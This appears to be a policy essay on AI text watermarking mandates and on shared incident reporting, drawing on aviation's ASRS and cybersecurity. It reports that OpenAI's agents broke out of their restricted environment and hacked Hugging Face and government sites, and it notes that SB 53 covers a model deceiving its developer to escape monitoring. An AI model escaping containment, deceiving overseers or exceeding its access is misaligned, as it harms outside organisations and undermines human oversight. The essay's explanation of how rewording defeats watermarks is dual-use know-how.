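California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the law requires large providers to offer detection tools and embed disclosures in images, video and audio. A provider is large under the law if its system has more than a million monthly users. Companies therefore don't have to mark text, where marking works least well and annoys users most, but the law doesn't help teachers identify AI-written essays.

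China's labelling rules, which have applied since September 2025, do cover text and require both visible and hidden labels. They also go further than the European rules by requiring platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden labels. However, the compulsory hidden label is stored in a file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies text out of a chatbot. Anyone can delete the visible label by hand, although the rules forbid doing so to deceive.

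Only the European rules put much pressure on providers to build a signal into the wording itself. But one region's law can change a company's product worldwide if the company finds it simplest to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This effect occurred with only one of the two providers that started watermarking text in 2026.

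### Two ways to comply

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code, but they made nearly opposite choices about how far to go beyond it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026 for new models, with older ones to follow | In the weeks after 5 October 2026 |
| Own products | Marked worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Customers who build on its models | Marked | Unmarked unless the customer turns marking on |
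| Access through cloud partners | Marked | In preparation in October |
| Text detector | Private preview for eligible organisations and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic says it marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. It is still evaluating other approaches, so worldwide marking may not last. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* reports that users can't turn the mark off and that the company first disclosed the change in a help-centre update.

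That help page, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists models as old as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. At the least random setting, a model always picks the most likely word, so there are no random choices in which to embed a mark.

OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and is introducing it in phases. It says it started in one region to leave "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Businesses that build on its models can use the mark in any country, but only if they switch it on. The audit of image generators found that marks often went missing when one company used another's model, and the same could happen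 with text if the mark is off by default.

A regional rollout adds much less to coverage than the company's size suggests. Suppose OpenAI's models write 40 percent of all AI text, a fifth of this goes to people in the EU, and the detector catches 80 percent of marked text. Marking only the EU text then adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064 to the product of coverage and detection, which determines how much a reader can infer from a missing mark. A provider a quarter of OpenAI's size that marked everywhere, with an equally good detector, would add 0.08.

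### Did customers leave?

Anthropic's announcement tested the fear in OpenAI's survey in practice. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report of 14 August, which found dozens of people on X who said they had cancelled because of the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four of them. One, whose plan cost at least $100 a month, was moving to Grok and the coding tool Cursor, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations.

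The posts and Anthropic's statement can both be accurate. Suppose a service with a million subscribers normally loses 50,000 a month. If 2,000 more left over a watermark, monthly cancellations would rise by only 4 percent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Anthropic's statement also covered only the first few days, before many subscriptions had come up for renewal. The company also had an interest in playing down the protest.

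The protest is also weak evidence of why people left. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that people often announce on X that they are leaving an AI company, and that some who did so that week also cited a newspaper article about the business past of the chief executive's wife. Anthropic's explanation, published on the day of the Business Insider report, said that future models would add the watermark, so some people may have left before Claude had marked anything they wrote.

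Revenue figures don't settle it either. 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026) raises the possibility of a wave of cancellations in its headline, because growth at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had slowed to 5.2 percent after a nearly sixfold rise earlier in the year. But the figures end on 10 August, the Monday the complaints began, so the slowdown came before the protest. The article also points to new usage limits and competition from OpenAI's Codex.

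The evidence does rule out a sudden, visible exodus. If about 30 percent of Claude's customers had sharply cut their spending, Anthropic would have had trouble saying that nothing had changed. A loss of 1 or 2 percent could have gone unnoticed outside the company.

OpenAI's rollout is a better natural experiment (one that researchers didn't set up) than Anthropic's. OpenAI marks text only in the EU, so it can compare how use of ChatGPT changed there and elsewhere after October. Anthropic marked everyone's text at once and has no such comparison. But OpenAI's figures would only show how much use a company loses by marking text when its main rivals do too, because European users can't avoid marked text by switching to Claude or Gemini. Claude's users outside Europe can switch to an unmarked ChatGPT, so their behaviour over a year or so would show more about the losses from marking text before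 rivals do.

In August, Anthropic tried to reassure its users that watermarks wouldn't be specific to Claude, because other major developers had signed the same code. In October, OpenAI followed the code but didn't watermark text in most of the world. A mandate had got both companies to start watermarking, but outside the EU each could decide how widely to do it, and so how much of the market to leave to the other.

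### Short passages and edited ones

OpenAI published detection rates for its watermark, textGrain. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked text, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17 percent.

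The code requires marking only for text of 200 tokens or more, and most product reviews and social media posts are shorter. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector misses one in five unedited psychology passages.

Editing seems to have a disproportionate effect partly because a word's score in the knockout depends on the words before it. If the software uses the last four, changing one word scrambles the scores of that word and the next four. A word keeps its score only if it and the four words before it are unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance of that is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24 percent. The simple detector described earlier would then catch about 7 percent of 200-word passages instead of 89 percent.

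If the changes all fell in one paragraph, about three-quarters of the scores would survive, and the same detector would still catch about 63 percent. A student who rewrites only an essay's introduction therefore damages the watermark much less than one who swaps words throughout. TextGrain may use the surrounding words differently, but any method that ties its signal to them is vulnerable to scattered edits to some degree.

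Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but that rewriting every word will. It gives no detection rates, but its claim is compatible with OpenAI's figures, since a mark can partly survive and still be too faint to detect. Anyone with a second AI model can use it to reword a passage, so hiding its origin doesn't require special removal tools.

### One key each

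Anthropic can use its key to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage. Other companies have different keys and perhaps different methods, so a reader who doesn't know which model to suspect has to check for each company's watermark separately.

Each extra detector adds false alarms. If a university ran ten detectors, each with an independent 1 percent false-alarm rate, on 1,000 honest essays, it would wrongly flag about 96 of them, compared with about 10 if it ran only one.

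The university could bring the number back to about 10 by holding each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but the detectors would then miss more passages. At the stricter setting, the simple detector catches about 68 percent of 200-word passages instead of 89 percent, although it still catches about 98 percent of 400-word passages. A fragmented system can therefore be as accurate as a unified one only on longer texts.

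OpenAI adopted Google's watermark for images, and one website can now check for both companies' marks. But OpenAI built its own watermark for text, textGrain. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID's text version, so it had a technical reason not to use Google's. It also plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let others adopt it. Even with a shared method, the detectors would stay separate as long as each company kept its own key. To combine them, someone would have to run a common service that held all the keys, or passed each text to every provider, and then set one threshold for the combined result. Companies would have to trust that service, since anyone who obtained a company's key could use it to forge that company's mark.

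No such service exists for the public. A newspaper has to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI separately. Anthropic's preview is open to regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, civil society groups and others, while OpenAI approves applicants case by case. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because it could miss marks or raise false alarms. These restrictions protect people from careless accusations, but they also mean that most readers don't benefit from the marks yet.

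### Privacy, stigma and proofreading

Some users fear that a watermark could identify them. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor the key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. OpenAI says its detector reports only whether it finds a mark. These answers offer some reassurance, but they describe a choice the companies have made. A provider could give each customer a different key and use it to identify whose text it was, and outsiders could not easily notice.

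Other users worry about what clients, employers and teachers will think. Gizmodo observes that some of those who cancelled admit they don't want anyone to detect AI in work that a person was supposed to do. The watermark is meant to make that detection possible, so no reply will satisfy them. Programmers who aren't hiding AI use have less to worry about, because most code leaves little room for a watermark, although comments in the code can hold one.

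Axios raises a more understandable complaint, that press officers who use Claude to proofread their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. Anthropic answers that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects ten words in a 400-word statement, the share of 1s in the simple model rises from 50 percent to 50.3 percent, which is too small a change for any detector to pick up.

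Translation is different, because Claude chooses every word. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation is as thoroughly marked as a text Claude wrote from scratch. Anthropic says a detected mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. This is close to the unfairness to second-language writers that OpenAI worried about in 2024, and better detectors won't remove it. A school that allows translation tools would have to ask the student for drafts or notes before treating a detected mark as evidence of cheating.

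## Case evidence: shared incident reporting

One company's report of an accident can protect all of its rivals, unlike a watermark on its text, which does little for them. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

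One shared report might have prevented the crash, even if no other airline had reported anything. Recurring faults are harder to spot because two matching accidents must both be reported, and the chance of that falls with the square of the reporting rate. Estimating a base rate, or how often a kind of failure happens, is harder still. To work out that an agent deletes the wrong files once in a million tasks, someone needs to know about nearly all the deletions and the total number of tasks. Companies also have to describe their accidents in comparable terms, or an analyst may not notice that two accidents match.

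### Why a company might stay silent

A company that reports an accident risks bad publicity or a lawsuit, and may help rivals copy its methods or attackers find its weak points. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that sharing can break down even without any of these risks.

In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on computer security and how much of what they learn to share. In the simplest version, if a firm shares half of its information, each dollar it spends protects its partner as well as 50 cents of the partner's own money would. Suppose that each firm would spend $10 million if it were alone. If both share half, each will spend

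(10 − 0.5 × 10) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 6.67

or about $6.7 million. Each also gets $3.3 million worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as before for two-thirds of the cost.

If the first firm stops sharing, the second gets no help and goes back to spending $10 million. The second still shares half of what it learns, so the first gets $5 million worth of protection and spends only $5 million. Not sharing saves the first firm another $1.7 million. The second firm gains nothing by continuing to share, and once it stops, each firm spends $10 million again. Gordon and colleagues prove that when firms choose freely, the only stable outcome is that no firm shares.

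This result assumes that firms cut their own spending when they receive information, but they may not do so after AI accidents. A provider that hears about a rival's runaway agent might spend more on containing its own. The model also covers only one round of decisions, whereas companies that deal with each other for years can stop sharing information with a partner that shares none in return.

Sharing can also benefit the firms more than the public. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still gains, because it saves more than it expects to lose, but the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the two firms, so customers might be worse off.

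Gordon and colleagues suggest making each firm pay for its partner's losses. Suppose a breach would cost the second firm $100 million and would have a 5 percent chance of happening if both firms shared and spent as they should. The first firm would receive a fixed $5 million but pay $100 million if the second firm suffered a breach. It would then have as much reason to protect its partner as itself, and the payments would average out to zero. Someone would have to verify the losses and know how each firm's choices affect the risk, which nobody can do yet for rare AI accidents. Subsidies, insurance and regulation are cruder but more practical.

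Fisher (2003) describes a model by two Harvard researchers, including Stuart Schechter, in which firms that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. The researchers expected many of the benefits to take time to appear. The model gives firms a selfish reason to share when attackers, such as burglars and hackers, choose their targets, but a faulty AI agent will malfunction whether or not its owner shares information.

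### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged industries that run critical infrastructure to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs. Companies in the same industry would tell each other about security breaches and ways to prevent them, and the government would pass on warnings of its own. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes the centres as part of a wider effort to collect information on failed attacks as well as successful ones.

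Joining and reporting were voluntary, and companies got no reward for doing either. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey that asked whom companies notified after a security incident. About 48 percent of respondents said no one, and fewer than 10 percent said an ISAC. Companies appear to have had plenty to report. *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, cites a 2001 survey in which over 90 percent of respondents had detected a breach in the past year.

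Some respondents may have worked in industries without a centre, so participation among members was probably higher than 10 percent. But the trade magazine Network Computing observed that members of such groups typically waited for others to share first, because they didn't want to expose their weaknesses. These surveys are more than 20 years old, so they show how the centres started rather than how well they work today. In 2022, Congress supplemented voluntary sharing with a law to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the federal cybersecurity agency.

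Sharing information about software flaws has worked much better. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives every publicly known flaw its own number, so that researchers and security tools can refer to it consistently. The list had 141,076 entries by 2020, according to Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). A company can describe a flaw without admitting that anyone has used it to break in, so flaws are less embarrassing to report than accidents.

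### Fifty years of pilots' mistakes

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report their mistakes. But the FAA could also suspend their licences for those mistakes, so it paid NASA, which has no such power, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened on 15 April 1976.

If a pilot accidentally strays from an assigned altitude and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but won't impose a fine or suspension. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this protection applies only if the mistake was not deliberate and did not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years. Pilots can get this protection even if the FAA already knows about the mistake from another source, according to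 *nasa asrs reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA.

A pilot therefore gains by filing a report even if no other pilot ever does, so the system didn't need a critical mass to get started. It received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total was over 2.3 million. The ISACs, by contrast, asked companies to take a risk for the benefit of others and offered them nothing in return.

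NASA protects people who report incidents by keeping no record of who they are. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the sender with questions. Staff then return the part of the form with the sender's name, which serves as proof of filing. They remove any other identifying details and destroy the original. The most useful reports go into a public database that any airline can search.

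By April 2026, NASA had issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to act on them, but people often do. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X after an alert that some pavement markings could confuse pilots. NASA also says reports contributed to a 1981 rule on distractions in the cockpit and to the development of collision-warning systems.

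Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so many other things have changed that it is impossible to measure how much the reports contributed. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented.

Even 100,000 reports a year can't show how often safety problems occur. Pilots and other staff filed 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Reports probably fell in 2020 because the pandemic reduced flights, not because flying became safer. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed the high number in 2023, but more reports could mean more mistakes, more flights or more honesty. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on how often a problem appears in the reports.

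### What the newspapers notice

AI has no equivalent of the ASRS, but it has public incident databases. McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation records and the list of software flaws, but warned that AI would be harder to catalogue because people can use it in any setting. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it before publication. On 5 May 2024 the database held 657 incidents, and a similar collection, AIAAIC, held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Neither rewards reporting, and combining them takes work because they record different details.

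The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which draws reports of harm from reputable news media. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, such as what kind of harm occurred and whom it affected. The framework is voluntary for companies.

These projects define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If an engineer stops an AI agent just before it wipes a hospital's records, only the AI Incident Database's definition covers the event. The AI Incident Database also hosts several systems for classifying incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to every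 entry.

Despite these gaps, the databases have been useful. Sidhu and colleagues cite studies that used them to find recurring kinds of harm and to compare the risks developers had expected with the harm that occurred. The share of all incidents that the databases cover is unknown and probably small, so their usefulness is good evidence that partial reporting has value.

Incident databases built from press reports are much less reliable as a picture of what usually goes wrong. Suppose that AI systems cause 100 visible harms and 900 near misses in a year, and that the press covers half of the harms but only 1 percent of the near misses. The database would contain 50 harms and 9 near misses, so near misses would make up about 15 percent of its entries, although they were 90 percent of actual incidents. It would also contain more about famous companies than obscure ones.

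Near misses teach safety lessons with the least harm, as the crew that cleared the mountain near Dulles showed. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing so in AI. AI companies may not notice every near miss. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, and automated monitoring detected the rest. A provider relying only on its own software would have missed many of the incidents that people reported, or learned of them later.

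### Who has to tell whom

AI companies could tell each other about their accidents. Participants in a 2023 workshop thought this could start with an informal meeting between laboratories, but they weren't sure what would count as an incident or why companies would take part, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The group is small enough for each member to notice if another never contributes, but outsiders can't tell whether members disclose their own embarrassing failures or mostly warn each other about attackers.

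Governments have begun to require reports as well. The main schemes differ in what they cover and where the information goes:

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | What they report | How fast | What other developers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Deaths and other serious harm, including to infrastructure and basic rights | 2 to 15 days | No direct access |
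| EU code for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most powerful models, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days | No direct access |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A yearly anonymised summary |
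| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | No direct access |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members, to each other | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | No public deadline | Members only |
| US-China channel | Each government, to the other | Not announced | Not announced | No direct access |

In California, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger. Illinois has passed its own law with incident reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

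A legal duty to report can stop companies from reading others' reports while filing none. But most of these laws require companies to report to a government and don't require the government to pass the information on to other developers. According to the guide *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, California's Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports out of public records and writes an anonymised annual summary for the governor and legislature. A developer might therefore wait many months to learn about a rival's accident, and the summary might not contain enough detail to prevent a repeat. By contrast, NASA's alerts give airports and manufacturers the details they need without revealing who reported the problem.

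The laws also leave out most near misses. Article 73 covers only harm that has happened. California's definition includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must greatly raise the risk of a catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, and says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

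The channel between Washington and Beijing has a different purpose. If a runaway AI system caused a power cut, for example, a warning could stop the other government from mistaking the power cut for an attack. The two governments announced the channel after President Xi's state visit in September 2026. In both announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents but don't define an incident or say when either side must use the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel needs only two participants, so critical mass isn't a problem, though each side still has to trust what the other tells it.

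### The hack below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their restricted environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The state of California said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other developers would want to learn from a case like this, since their own agents might do the same.

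Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the state should have kept an earlier, broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law. The request may be sincere, but it also suits OpenAI, because its own accident was already public and a stricter duty to report would mostly expose its rivals' accidents.

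More hacks by OpenAI's models came to light afterwards, including some of government websites in Australia and the United States. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations because its models had got past their security or affected their services. By 2 October, the attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and in November the state sued. The attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

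CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) says the lawsuit is about missing safeguards, and the investigation began before OpenAI announced the 100 notices, so California did not sue OpenAI for being open. Even the protection for pilots doesn't cover accidents or crimes. But another developer whose agent has broken into a server unnoticed might learn from these events that it is safer to say nothing.

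### When silence pays

Suppose only the developer knows about such a break-in, which did no damage. If it reports the break-in, it faces a 20 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $50 million, for an average cost of $10 million. If it says nothing, there is a 5 percent chance that someone will find out, and the scandal would cost $100 million. The average cost of silence is only $5 million, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet.

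A government could make reporting cheaper than silence in this example by raising the chance of discovery above 10 percent or the cost of being caught above $200 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add only $50,000 to the average cost of silence. Protecting companies that report could work better. Reporting would become the cheaper choice if that protection reduced the chance of a lawsuit to less than 10 percent.

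*Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation. It recommends separating reports from liability and having independent investigators, because otherwise companies may suppress reports or regulators may use them for political ends. For example, a law could bar regulators from using a company's own report as evidence but let them act on anything they learn by other means. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before SB 53, described confidentiality and limited immunity as ways to encourage reporting. SB 53 adopted confidentiality but doesn't shield companies from penalties in exchange for reporting.

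Immunity can protect a careless company and leave its victims without compensation. The pilots' scheme limits this problem by excluding deliberate violations and people with a recent record of them. Similar limits could work for AI companies, but one provider may have many incidents in a year, so a rule that allows only one every five years would soon stop protecting it.

Naming companies in accident reports creates another problem. If ten companies each publish five accidents a year, none of them stands out. If nine stop, the tenth appears to be the only company with accidents, although it may just be the most honest. Each company that leaves makes those that still report look worse, so a database with names can collapse as a telephone network does when it loses subscribers. Removing the names prevents this in aviation, where thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. There are only a few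 leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one a report was about even without its name.

One way around this would be to collect reports from the engineers who see the near misses instead of from their employers, as NASA does with pilots. The engineers would need protection from their employers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Duball, one of them had been the company's contact with outside evaluators during its review of the Hugging Face hack. The three dispute OpenAI's account, but whoever is right, colleagues who know of other incidents may now hesitate to discuss them with anyone outside the company.

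A trusted channel can greatly increase reporting and improve the reports. Air traffic controllers could always report to the ASRS, but before they got their own programme, they supplied only about 1 percent of its reports. In 2010 and 2011, after NASA began receiving copies of reports from the new programme, the number of controllers' reports rose to about 10 percent of the system's previous yearly total, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. ASRS officials said the reports had also become more candid and detailed.
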